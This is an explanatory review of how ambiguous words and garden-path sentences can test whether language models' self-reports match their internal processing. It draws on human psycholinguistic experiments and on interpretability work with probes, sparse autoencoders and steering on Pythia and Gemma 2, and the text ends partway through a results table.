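# Ambiguous Words and Sentences as a Test of Language Models' Reports About Themselves

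## The comparison, and why ambiguous language suits it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text piece by piece, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When people ask a chatbot about itself, its reply often includes a self-report, which is a statement about its own state, for instance that it is unsure between two answers. The value of a self-report depends on whether it matches what happens inside the model. For most questions this is hard to check, because nobody knows beforehand which internal states to look for. Self-reports about ambiguous words and sentences are easier to check, because the text has only a few readings (possible meanings or grammatical structures), and researchers can list these before the model receives it.

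The fragment "After the politician signed the bill", from *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024), can be read in two ways. "The bill" may be the object of "signed", in which case a comma could follow. It may instead be the subject of a new clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer", where the sentence does not name what the politician signed. Most readers settle on the first reading and notice the second only when they reach "was".

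Researchers can measure how strongly a model represents each structure at the word "bill", and they can ask the model how sure it is that "the bill" is the object. Suppose the measurement gives the object reading a weight of 80 per cent, and the model answers "about 80 per cent". A single match could be luck, so agreement has to hold across many fragments, with the model's stated uncertainty rising and falling with the competition between readings. Competition here is the degree, by some stated measure, to which the model represents two incompatible readings at once. No published study has yet run this whole comparison on ambiguous words or sentences, although researchers have tested several of its parts separately.

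The wording of the question matters because a model can answer "Is this sentence ambiguous?" from general knowledge of English grammar, whereas "How unsure were you about the role of 'the bill'?" is about the model itself. Hanna and Mueller, who found signs of both structures inside a small model, make a related distinction between representing an ambiguity and recognising it. A model could represent both structures without any mechanism that detects the conflict between them, and it would then have nothing to base a report on.

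### Kinds of ambiguity

Ambiguity can lie in a single word. "Bill" is a homograph, a spelling shared by words with different meanings, and can refer to a draft law, an invoice or a duck's beak. Linguists distinguish homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated and have separate origins, from polysemes, whose senses are related and share an origin. The draft law and the beak are homonyms, while the draft law and the invoice are polysemes because both senses grew out of a word for a written document. DeLong, Trott and Kutas (2022), in *Offline dominance and zeugmatic similarity normings of variably ambiguous words*, cite a count in which polysemes make up 84 per cent of English words and homonyms 7 per cent. They caution that no sharp line separates the two groups. Their example is "panel", which can mean a section of a door or a group of experts, two senses with a shared history that few speakers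 would guess. Homonyms are safer material for a test that needs two clearly distinct readings.

Sentence structure can also be ambiguous, either lastingly or temporarily. "The politician watched the senator with binoculars" remains ambiguous at the end because it doesn't establish who had the binoculars. In "After the politician signed the bill", the ambiguity lasts only until the next words. If "was" follows, "the bill" can no longer be the object of "signed", so "was" is the disambiguating word. A garden-path sentence is one whose opening favours one structure but whose later words require another. Ambiguity in a word can also be lasting or temporary. In "The politician lost the bill", the meaning of "bill" may stay unclear unless the sentence continues with something like "and could not pay the waiter".

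Experiments rely on three standard types of garden-path sentence, each named for its two possible structures. In NP/Z sentences, a verb could take a noun phrase as its object or have no object at all (Z stands for "zero"). In NP/S sentences, a verb could take either a noun phrase or a whole clause as its object (S stands for "sentence"). In MV/RR sentences, a verb could be the main verb or part of a reduced relative clause. The examples with the lamb come from *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026).

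| Type | Sentence | What the opening suggests | What the later words require | What removes the ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician signed the bill was sent to the printer. | The politician signed the bill. | "Signed" has no object. | A comma after "signed" |
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained calm. | The girl found a lamb. | The girl found something to be the case. | "That" after "found" |
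| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | The girl gave food to a lamb. | Somebody served lamb to the girl. | "Who was" before "fed" |

### What researchers can measure inside a model

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares models including GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64. Each layer adds to the numbers in two steps, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms the numbers at each token separately. The numbers at any given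 point are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activations into a probability for every token that might come next.

Ding (2026) explains in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* that the model computes a word's activations when it reads the word and does not revise them. When the model reads "was", the activations at "the bill" still carry whatever structure it favoured earlier, and later tokens can retrieve them through attention. The model can therefore use this record of its earlier state when it answers a question about itself at the end of the text. But it could also ignore the record and analyse the sentence afresh, because the words are still available.

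The simplest measurement uses only the probabilities. Surprisal expresses how unexpected a word was, given the words before it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. The link to ambiguity is that an ideal predictor would average over the readings. In the case of the bill:

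p("was") = p(object reading) × p("was" | object reading) + p(subject reading) × p("was" | subject reading)

In an invented example, the object reading has a weight of 0.9 and makes "was" practically impossible, while the subject reading has a weight of 0.1 and gives "was" a probability of 0.3. The overall probability of "was" is then 0.03, and its surprisal is about 5.1 bits. A comma after "signed" would bring the weight of the subject reading close to 1, and the surprisal would fall to about 1.7 bits. But the same 0.03 could come from a subject reading with a weight of 0.5 that gives "was" a probability of 0.06, so researchers cannot distinguish strong competition from weak by surprisal alone. Ordinary language models also do not compute this sum explicitly. As Timkey and colleagues point out, any syntactic structure in them is implicit, and researchers have to look for it in the activations.

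One way to do so is with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from activations. According to Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, a probe can be as simple as a linear or logistic regression. Given enough sentences of known structure, a probe can learn to output the probability that "the bill" is the object of "signed". However, a probe may pick up information in the activations that has no influence on what the model does next.

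A sparse autoencoder works without labelled examples. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a set of activations *x* as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

*f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*_d) + *b*ₑ), and *x̂* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

Here *W* and *b* are numbers that the autoencoder learns, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training pushes the reconstruction *x̂* towards *x* and penalises non-zero entries in *f*, so most entries are zero for any given text. Each entry measures one feature, a direction that tends to respond to one recognisable property. Researchers identify the property from the texts that activate the feature most. If a feature for objects and a feature for subjects are both active at "bill", that is evidence of competition.

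Probes and features only show what is present, so researchers intervene to find out what the model uses. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they might run the model on "After the politician rejected the bill", where "the bill" must be the object, and insert the activations at "bill" into the run with "signed". If "was" then becomes less probable, those activations carried structural information that affects the prediction. The two texts have to line up token by token, and Scott and colleagues discarded more than half of their candidate word pairs because of this requirement. In steering, researchers keep the text the same and add to or suppress a direction in the activations. They could, for instance, strengthen the subject feature at "bill" and weaken the object feature.

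### Accurate and grounded reports

Suppose a model says that it was unsure about "the bill", and a probe finds strong competition between the readings. The report is accurate because it agrees with the internal measurement, but it may not depend on the internal state. Linguistics textbooks describe sentences of this type as ambiguous, and a model that has learned from them may simply repeat this. It would then give the same answer even when its activations favoured the object reading alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its training taught it to, without inspecting its own architecture.

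A report is grounded if the internal state causes it, so that if the state were different, the report would change accordingly. A grounded report can still be inaccurate, as when a model's stated uncertainty rises and falls with competition but is always far too high. A faithful report is both accurate and grounded. Some papers call any accurate report faithful, and Hanna and Mueller use "faithfulness" to mean how well a selected part of a model reproduces the behaviour of the whole.

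In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) include both conditions in their definition of introspection. A model's report about its own inner state or workings must be correct, and that state or those workings must have helped to cause the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the answer included the claim that it had read the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing so, and they attributed the answer to imitation of human writers. They also asked about temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model wrote a sentence about elephants and judged the setting from the sentence's style. At a low setting it wrote a plain sentence and answered "low", and at a high setting it wrote an eccentric one and answered "high". Not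 every attempt succeeded, but Comșa and Shanahan count the successful ones as a minimal form of introspection, because the setting shaped the sentence and the sentence led to the answer.

Researchers dispute whether this is enough, since anyone who read the same elephant sentence could have reached the same verdict. Lindsey therefore also requires internality, meaning that the causal path may not run through the model's own output. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites critics of the temperature case who ask for privileged access, meaning information about the model's state that an observer of the text lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have such access as mixed. The same dispute applies to ambiguity. A model might continue the fragment with a comma and a new clause, then conclude from its own continuation that it had taken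 "the bill" as the object. Comșa and Shanahan could accept that conclusion as introspective, but Lindsey could not, because the model drew it from its own output.

A report can also be causally linked to a state without being specific to it. *Don't Ask* (2026) examines models' numerical ratings of their own states. Steering shifted the ratings in the expected direction, but a rating was often more strongly associated with the probe for another state than with the probe for the state being rated. A report about "the bill" should therefore respond specifically to competition between its two structures, not to just any disturbance.

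### What ambiguous items offer

Researchers know the alternatives before the experiment begins. With a garden-path sentence, as Ding observes, they know which analysis the later words override, how strong it was and where the override happens. A report can therefore be right or wrong about something definite. This wasn't possible with the elephant poem, because nobody could list the internal states that a true account of the "creative process" would have to mention.

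Changing one word can also remove the ambiguity. Hanna and Mueller replace "signed" with "rejected", which needs an object, or with "arrived", which cannot take one. Topic and length hardly change, but only one structure remains. The versions are not perfectly matched, because "After the politician arrived the bill" looks odd without a comma, and that oddity can itself raise surprisal. Futrell, Wilcox and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects*, dealt with this by varying both the comma and the verb. In the bill example, their design would measure how much omitting the comma after "signed" raises surprisal at "was", then subtract the increase from omitting it after "arrived". The difference reflects the possibility of an object rather than the missing comma.

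Anyone who reads the text can see a changed word, so a report that changes with it may still be a good guess. Steering avoids this problem in principle, because it changes the competition between readings without changing the sentence.

Finally, psycholinguists have studied ambiguous words and sentences for decades, and their data help in choosing test material. DeLong and colleagues collected word associations for 558 ambiguous words to estimate how dominant each meaning is. Timkey and colleagues draw on reading times from 2,000 people for all three types of garden-path sentence. These figures cannot replace a measurement inside the model. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022), Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen found that surprisal from their models predicted where people slow down but greatly underestimated how much. However,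 well-known garden-path sentences and commentary on them are probably in the text that models learn from, which makes a model more likely to give the textbook answer. New sentences on the old patterns reduce this risk, though a model may have learned to recognise the patterns too.

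## Human experiments: how readers resolve ambiguity and how much of it they notice

Psycholinguists use behaviour to infer how strongly a reader has each meaning of an ambiguous word like "bill" in mind. They mainly measure how quickly people respond to a word and where their eyes stop, and in a few experiments they have also asked people what they noticed. Most of the ambiguous sentences used to test language models come from this work. People often cannot report what shaped their understanding of a sentence, so the work also provides a human precedent for any gap between what a language model reports and how it processes a sentence.

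### Two meanings of one word

Experiments on homographs often use priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after hearing something related to it. Participants listen to a sentence while a string of letters appears on a screen, and press a button to indicate whether the letters form a word. *Hitting the Right Pitch*, a meta-analysis of such experiments, gives the example "The janitor found several roaches, insects, and other bugs", with "ant", "spy" or an unrelated word on the screen. If people respond faster to "spy" than to the unrelated word, the listening-device meaning of "bugs" has been activated, even though the sentence is plainly about insects.

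David Swinney found this in *Lexical Access during Sentence Comprehension* (1979), using sentences much like this one. When the letters appeared straight after "bugs", participants responded faster to both "ant" and "spy". When the letters appeared three syllables later, they responded faster only to "ant". Swinney concluded that listeners briefly activate all the meanings of a homograph and then use the context to select one.

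Rare meanings seem to behave in the same way. Onifer and Swinney (1981), in *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension*, used homographs with one meaning that accounts for at least 75 per cent of uses and another for less than 25 per cent. According to *Cross modal lexical decision*, an online introduction to the method, both meanings showed priming at first, whichever one the sentence favoured, but after 1.5 seconds only the meaning that fitted the sentence did. But the experiments in *Context Can Constrain Lexical Access* (1986) indicate that context can restrict activation to a single suitable meaning from the start. If so, a listener can hear a homograph in a sentence without its meanings competing.

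Eye-tracking gives a second measure, how long the eyes rest on a word. In *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading* (Rayner and Duffy, 1986), readers looked no longer at ambiguous nouns than at comparable unambiguous ones, although further analysis suggested that the likelihood of each meaning mattered. *Lexical Ambiguity and Fixation Times in Reading* (Duffy, Morris and Rayner, 1988) followed this up by separating balanced homographs, whose two meanings are about equally common, from biased homographs, which have one dominant meaning. When nothing before the word pointed to either meaning, readers looked longer at balanced homographs than at control words, but not at biased ones. When the earlier context supported the less common meaning, they looked longer at biased homographs than at control words, but not at balanced ones.

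One explanation for both results is that readers slow down when two meanings have similar support. The meanings of a balanced homograph are about equally common, and those of a biased homograph come to have similar support when context favors the less common one. However, Rayner and Duffy also found that people look longer at rare words of any kind, and a word used in its less common meaning is in effect a rare word. A long look at a biased homograph may therefore reflect the effort of finding an unusual meaning, with little competition between the two meanings.

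### Sentences that mislead

*Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension* (Frazier and Rayner, 1982) is the classic eye-tracking experiment on ambiguous sentence structure. It tested two rules that readers might follow when a structure is uncertain. Under late closure, they attach new words to the phrase or clause they are already building, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed". Under minimal attachment, they choose the simplest structure that fits so far. Readers took longer over sentences that turned out to break these rules, and the delay began when they first looked at the part of the sentence that removed the ambiguity.

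Readers who run into trouble with a sentence don't always recover. Christianson and colleagues (2001) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and then asked whether the man hunted the deer. Many people answered yes, even though "hunted" has no object, just like "signed" in the sentence about the bill. They may have been making a reasonable guess, since a man who hunts near a running deer is probably hunting that deer. The researchers therefore also used verbs such as "dressed", which means "dressed oneself" when it has no object. After reading "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", people still tended to say that Anna dressed the baby.

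Such answers were common in a much larger experiment. In *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (Huang, Arehalli and colleagues, 2024), 2,000 people read garden-path sentences and answered a question after each one. Some questions checked whether they had resolved the ambiguity, such as "Did the girl feed the lamb?" after a sentence in which somebody served lamb to the girl. Readers answered these questions correctly 37 per cent of the time for NP/Z sentences like the one about the deer, and 44 per cent of the time for MV/RR sentences like the one about the lamb, both below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They answered questions about other aspects of garden-path sentences correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, so they had been paying attention.

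Someone who says that the man hunted the deer has misread the grammar, but may still be accurately describing the reading that remains in mind. The same applies to a model. Its answer to "Who hunted the deer?" can be checked against the grammar, but checking its answer to "Which reading did you favour?" requires a measurement of the model.

### One structure or several

Psycholinguists have disputed for decades whether a reader holds one structure at a time or several. On the serial view, which Lyn Frazier developed, the reader commits to one structure and builds another if that one fails. Ferreira and Henderson (1991) write that this early commitment causes the garden path in Frazier's model, and note that others explain garden paths differently. On the parallel view, the reader keeps several structures, each with a weight, and new words shift the weights. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen place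 between these views a 1996 proposal by Dan Jurafsky, in which readers keep a limited number of structures and drop the least likely.

Both serial and parallel readers would slow down at the disambiguating word, the first to build a new structure and the second to shift a large amount of weight from one reading to another, so the slowdown can't show which kind of reader people are. Sentences that stay ambiguous are a better test. Huang and colleagues included "Janet charmed the executive of the assistant who decides almost everything", where either person may be the one who decides. In two other versions, one of the nouns is plural and cannot go with "decides", so only one reading is possible.

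If readers hold both structures, the ambiguous version should be the easiest, because "decides" fits both and each adds to its probability. If readers attach the clause to the nearest noun, only the version that requires the more distant noun should cause difficulty. Huang and colleagues found the second pattern, with readers slowing by about 27 milliseconds when the clause belonged to the distant noun and showing no clear slowdown when it belonged to the near one.

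This favours the serial view, or a parallel view with a tight limit, but in earlier experiments the ambiguous version was easiest. Huang and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the task. People who expect easy questions may leave the structure unresolved, while people who expect hard ones choose a structure. If so, readers may not hold a fixed number of structures, and we cannot use human data to predict how many a language model will hold.

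### What people notice

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred competition between meanings from behaviour and did not ask participants whether they had noticed it. Donald MacKay did ask, in *To End Ambiguous Sentences* (1966). Participants completed fragments such as "Although he was continually bothered by the cold", where "the cold" may be the weather or an illness. They took longer to complete ambiguous fragments than unambiguous ones, although they generally reported not noticing the ambiguity. The second meaning apparently slowed them down without their being aware of it. However, they reported this only after completing a fragment, so they might have noticed the second meaning briefly and forgotten it.

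In James Lackner and Merrill Garrett's *Resolving Ambiguity* (1972), participants wore headphones and heard an ambiguous sentence in one ear, such as "The spy put out the torch as our signal to attack". At the same time, a quieter sentence in the other ear supported one of the readings, for instance by mentioning that the spy extinguished the torch. Participants had to attend to the first ear and paraphrase what they heard there. Their paraphrases tended to follow the reading that the quieter sentence supported, yet they could not report what they had heard in that ear.

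The two experiments concern different kinds of unawareness. MacKay's participants did not notice the ambiguity, whereas Lackner and Garrett's did not notice the information that resolved it, although their paraphrases correctly expressed the reading they had reached. A language model could likewise report its favoured reading correctly but be unable to report that other readings had competed with it, or what settled the competition. An experimenter who asks only which reading the model chose could not tell these two kinds of unawareness apart.

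People also tend to explain their behaviour when they lack access to its cause. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, participants memorised word pairs and later named a detergent. Those whose pairs included "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide. When asked why, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs and instead said that Tide was well known or that their mother used it.

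Another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe is even more relevant to language models. Participants read a file about a job applicant, judged her on several qualities and rated how much each fact in the file had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how much such facts would influence a judgement. Their guesses closely matched the participants' reports. For most of the qualities, neither the guesses nor the reports matched the influence that the experimenters had measured by varying the facts. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from shared ideas about what is likely to influence a person, whether they are asked about themselves or somebody else.

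This is the human version of a report without privileged access. But Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people about the causes of their behaviour. Someone can be unable to explain why they chose one reading and still know that the choice felt uncertain, so these results do not show that people, or models, cannot report uncertainty.

### Why human difficulty does not measure a model's competition

Human reading times already exist for many ambiguous sentences, and they could substitute for measurements inside a model if both came from the same process. Surprisal theory makes a version of that idea testable. It predicts that the time a word takes to read is proportional to its surprisal, so each extra bit should add the same number of milliseconds in simple and difficult sentences alike.

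The 2,000 readers pressed a key to reveal each sentence one word at a time, and each word turned back into dashes when they moved on. Huang and colleagues compared every garden-path sentence with its unambiguous version. They then used ordinary sentences from the same experiment to estimate how much each bit of surprisal adds to reading time.

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen work through a simplified form of the calculation for MV/RR sentences, with surprisal from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Over the disambiguating word and the two words after it, the ambiguity raises GPT-2's surprisal by about 4 bits. In ordinary sentences, each bit costs readers about 2 milliseconds:

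4 bits × 2 milliseconds per bit = 8 milliseconds

Readers actually slowed by more than 300 milliseconds over those three words, nearly 40 times the predicted amount. To predict that slowdown at the same rate, surprisal would have to rise by 150 bits, so the ambiguity would have to make the words about 10⁴⁵ times less probable. GPT-2 also failed to rank the three types by difficulty. At the word after the disambiguating word, where the effect was generally clearest, readers slowed by 202 milliseconds for MV/RR, 150 for NP/Z and 64 for NP/S, but the model's predictions for the three types overlapped.

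A later experiment found that much of the unpredicted delay occurred when readers looked back. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 368 people read the same kinds of sentence with the whole sentence in view. When readers moved on from the disambiguating word without looking back, the ambiguity slowed them by about 17 milliseconds, close to the 12 that GPT-2's surprisal predicted. But their eyes jumped back from that word 92 per cent more often than in the unambiguous versions, and the largest predicted increase was 8 per cent. When they jumped back from the following word, the ambiguity added 584 milliseconds before they got past it, and the largest prediction was 29.

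The average slowdown therefore combines many small delays with some very large ones. Timkey, Huang and colleagues attribute the large delays to failures to fit the word into the sentence, which readers then have to repair. They leave open whether these failures come from a conflict between two structures, from trouble retrieving earlier words from memory, or from having no suitable structure left. Standard language models have no direct counterpart to this extra time, because they pass every word through the same number of layers. The mismatch appeared with all 409 sets of surprisal estimates in the experiment, and larger models trained on more text predicted even smaller effects.

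### Attempts to close the gap

Perhaps language models are less surprised than people because they keep more structures available. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen tested this with recurrent neural network grammars. These models build explicit sentence structures as they predict words, which let the researchers set how many structures a model kept, from 1 to 1,000. The predicted slowdown was largest with roughly 2 to 10 structures. With only one, the model often built such poor structures that it gave the disambiguating word a low probability even in the unambiguous sentences.

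Even the largest predictions were far too small, and they remained so when the researchers forced the model down the garden path by removing every structure that would turn out to be correct. The model still gave the disambiguating word too much probability, although the word was ungrammatical under all the remaining structures. A limit on the number of structures therefore cannot explain the gap. Giving sentence structure more weight than word choice does not close it either. Arehalli and colleagues had calculated a separate surprisal for each word's grammatical role, and their estimates were still about ten times too small.

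Zhou, Stanojević and Hale (2026), in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*, replaced surprisal with a measure of how far a word changes the probabilities of the possible structures. In its simplest form, the measure is:

belief update = Σ p(structure after the word) × log₂ [p(structure after the word) / p(structure before the word)]

The sum runs over all the structures. Surprisal equals this update plus a second part, which is how unexpected the word remains once the reader has adjusted to the new structure. The invented example from the previous section shows why the split is useful. There, "was" had a probability of 0.03 and a surprisal of 5.1 bits in two quite different situations:

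| Weight of the subject reading before "was" | Probability of "was" under that reading | Belief update | Remaining surprise | Total surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.3 bits | 1.7 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.0 bit | 4.1 bits | 5.1 bits |

Surprisal is the same in both rows, but the belief update differs because the first reader had nearly ruled out the correct structure and the second had not. Zhou and colleagues computed such updates with a specially trained grammatical parser and a family of related formulas. Their measure was the only one they compared that ranked MV/RR, NP/Z and NP/S sentences in the same order of difficulty as human readers did. It still underestimated the slowdowns, and it was no better than the alternatives at predicting which sentences of a given type are hardest.

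*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping surprisal and changing the model. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences so that its surprisal would better estimate human reading times, then tested each version on sentences it had not seen. At the word after the disambiguating word, training raised the share of the human slowdown captured by the smallest GPT-2 from 7 to 73 per cent for MV/RR, from 15 to 73 per cent for NP/Z and from 19 to 83 per cent for NP/S.

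Training the model on MV/RR sentences alone also raised its predicted slowdown for NP/S sentences from about 10 to 52 milliseconds, so it had not just memorised particular constructions. The model also became better at predicting reading times for ordinary text, but worse at predicting the text itself. Yoshida and colleagues caution that if researchers may train a model in any way they like, they may always be able to find one whose surprisal fits, and then no reading-time data could refute surprisal theory. They did not examine what had changed inside the model. It may have come to favour the wrong structure more strongly, or it may simply have learned to give low probabilities to verbs in certain positions, so a good fit to human reading times is not evidence of human-like competition between structures.

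### What human data can do for tests on models

Human data are most useful before a model is tested, because they show that an item really has two readings. Huang and colleagues used a verb only if they had found it in a large collection of English texts, in the less common structure and with the same temporary ambiguity. They also had people rate the plausibility of the unambiguous versions, and revised the sentences until each type averaged above 5 on a 7-point scale. For homographs, dominance norms such as those of DeLong and colleagues separate balanced words from biased ones, a difference that clearly affects human readers.

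Reading times can also help to choose individual garden-path sentences. When Huang and colleagues randomly split their readers into two halves, the halves largely agreed on which sentences of each type were hardest, with reliabilities between 0.81 and 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement). The effects varied widely within each type. NP/Z sentences slowed readers by 59 to 258 milliseconds, and about a third of the NP/S sentences had no detectable effect. For the sentences about who "decides", however, reliability was only 0.18 to 0.44, too low for choosing single items.

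These figures don't measure how much competition an item causes in a model. Surprisal from the models that Huang and colleagues tested explained at best about half of the consistent differences between sentences of one type, so a sentence that is unusually hard for people need not be unusual for a model. Greater difficulty can even accompany less competition. In the table above, the reader who gave the correct structure a weight of only 0.1 felt little competition before "was" arrived, but had the larger belief update. A strong garden path misleads people because one reading dominates, so a model that said it had been confident at "the bill" could be right.

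Agreement between a model's self-reports and human reading times would be weak evidence that the reports are accurate. A model that rates "The girl fed the lamb remained calm" as harder than "The girl found the lamb remained calm" may only be repeating what it has learned about human readers.

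## Garden-path sentences: competing structures inside a model

The first evidence that language models track sentence structure came from surprisal. Futrell and colleagues reasoned that a word can only produce a garden-path effect if it contradicts the model's expectation about the structure. A jump in surprisal therefore shows that a model favoured one structure, but not whether it also represented the other. Hanna and Mueller looked for both structures in the models' activations. They chose Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, because sparse autoencoders for both were publicly available. Both models are very small by current standards.

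### The sentences and the score

Hanna and Mueller adapted 72 sentences from Arehalli and colleagues, 24 each of the NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR types, and cut them off just before the disambiguating word. An NP/S example is "The guitarist knew the song", which could end there or continue with "was too long". The unambiguous versions replace "knew" with "wrote", which makes the song an object, or "said", which makes it the start of a new clause, just as "rejected" or "arrived" replaces "signed" in the NP/Z example. All fragments of a type had the same number of tokens, so the verb and the final noun always fell in the same positions.

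To measure which reading a model preferred, they compared the probabilities of two possible next tokens:

preference = p(GP) − p(non-GP)

GP stands for the garden-path reading, the one most readers adopt first. For NP/Z fragments, p(GP) is the probability of a comma, because a comma after "After the politician signed the bill" makes "the bill" the object of "signed". For the other two types, p(GP) is the probability of a full stop. For all three types, p(non-GP) is the probability of "was".

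The score moved in the expected direction when the verb changed. With ambiguous verbs, both models preferred the garden-path reading of NP/Z fragments but the alternative reading of NP/S fragments. This fits the finding that people have less trouble with NP/S sentences.

The probability of a single token is a crude measure of a reading, because many other continuations fit each structure. Hanna and Mueller could not add up the probabilities of all of them, but early trials with larger sets of words gave the same results. The method failed for MV/RR fragments. After an unambiguous version such as "The woman shown the mail", Pythia gave little probability to either a full stop or "was", and its most likely next word was "to", which doesn't distinguish between the structures. Hanna and Mueller left this type out of most later analyses, so the main results come from 48 ambiguous fragments and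 do not cover the type that slows people down most.

### Finding the features behind a preference

Each of the autoencoders for Pythia has 32,768 features. The direct way to find out whether a feature matters is to set it to zero and see how much the preference score changes. Doing this for every feature would take too long, so Hanna and Mueller estimated the change from the slope of the score:

estimated effect = *a* × ∂*m*/∂*a*

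Here *a* is the feature's activation, *m* is the preference score, and ∂*m*/∂*a* is the slope, or how fast the score changes with the activation. If the activation is 0.5 and the slope is 0.4, the feature contributes about 0.2 to the score. The slope may be different at lower activations, which would make this estimate wrong, so they averaged it over several values between zero and *a*.

In Pythia, they kept the features whose estimated effect was above 0.1, which left 65 for NP/Z and 155 for NP/S. In Gemma 2, a slightly higher threshold left 182 and 179, respectively. They then labelled the features by hand from example texts.

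Most of Pythia's features were word detectors in the early layers. One responds only to "the", yet it affects which reading the model prefers, even though "the" is equally compatible with both. In the later layers, some features respond to subjects, some to objects, and some to places where a subordinate clause could end. In "After the politician signed the bill", the clause ends at "bill" if the bill is the object and at "signed" if it is not, so a clause-end feature distinguishes the two readings. Pythia's preference thus came partly from grammatical structure and partly from cues with no obvious connection to it.

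### Reversing the preferred reading

A label based on example texts can be wrong, so Hanna and Mueller tested the labels by steering. For NP/Z fragments, they set the subject features at the final noun to a high value and the object features to zero. They also strengthened the clause-end features at the verb and switched them off at the noun. If the labels were right, these changes should make the model treat "the bill" as the subject of a new clause. Pythia's preference reversed, and the opposite intervention made it prefer the garden-path reading of NP/S fragments. Changing the same number of randomly chosen features did not have this effect.

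The features came from a few dozen fragments, but steering them also worked on about 15,900 sentences from the larger collection by Huang and colleagues. This suggests they represent grammatical roles in general, not just the wording of the original fragments.

In Gemma 2, the intervention on NP/S fragments raised the probability of a full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and cut that of "was" to about one in a billion. The full stop, which fits the garden-path reading, was now more likely than "was", but more than 99 per cent of the probability went to other tokens. Steering can therefore reverse a preference and also disturb the model in other ways, and a change in the model's self-report might reflect only that disturbance.

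### Whether both readings are active together

Hanna and Mueller next asked whether an ambiguous fragment activates features for one reading or both. They recorded the activations of the grammatical features from Pythia's last three layers on the ambiguous fragments. Features for both the garden-path reading and the other reading were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. Since a sparse autoencoder keeps most features at zero on any given text, they took this as evidence that the model represents both readings.

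More than half the features in each group were active. If these shares are averages over fragments, at least some fragments must have activated features from both groups. If each fragment had activated features from only one group, the two shares could not add up to more than 100 per cent.

We cannot infer from these activations how strong the competition was. An activation of 0.4 is not a probability of 40 per cent, and two equally active features may influence the output to very different degrees. Hanna and Mueller also report average activations only for ambiguous fragments, so we do not know how active the features for the excluded reading would be after "rejected" or "arrived".

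The number of structures a model keeps doesn't measure competition between the two readings either, because all of the structures can follow the same reading. Timkey and colleagues could inspect every structure that their grammar-based models kept, and many differed only in details such as whether a prepositional phrase would follow "the lamb". Even when a model kept 1,000 structures, quite often all of them followed the misleading reading.

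### A check with parse probes

Probes are a second way to measure the readings, and unlike the first, they produce probabilities. Hanna and Mueller trained probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure. Each probe is a small neural network that takes Pythia's activations at two words and assigns a probability to each of three options: the first word depends on the second, the second depends on the first, or the two have no direct relation. In the garden-path reading, "the bill" depends on "signed", and in the other reading the two have no direct relation.

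The probes mostly favoured the object relation for NP/Z fragments and no relation for NP/S fragments, matching the model's preferences. They gave some probability to both readings in every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. Hanna and Mueller also traced which features the probes depended on, and recovered 35 to 45 per cent of the features they had already found in two of Pythia's later layers, far more than expected by chance.

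However, the probes also gave some probability to the wrong reading in the unambiguous versions. They were especially inaccurate on NP/Z fragments such as "After the politician arrived the bill", which normally need a comma. Some of the probability a probe gives to a second reading may therefore be probe error. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how much more probability the probe gives to the second reading in the ambiguous fragment than in the unambiguous version.

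Like a probe, the parser of Zhou and colleagues gives probabilities to structures, but it works from the words of the sentence and estimates how ambiguous the text is. A probe estimates how a particular model has represented that text. If a model's self-reports matched the parser but not the probe, the model would probably be describing the text rather than its own state.

### How much the features explain

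To check whether they had found the features that matter, Hanna and Mueller ran the models with only the selected features switched on, apart from the earliest layers, which they left intact. They compared the preference score in this reduced model with the score in the full model:

recovery = (score with selected features − score with none) / (score of full model − score with none)

A value of 1 would mean that the selected features reproduce the full model's preference. This is the quantity that they call faithfulness.

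| Model | NP/Z | NP/S |
|---|---|---|
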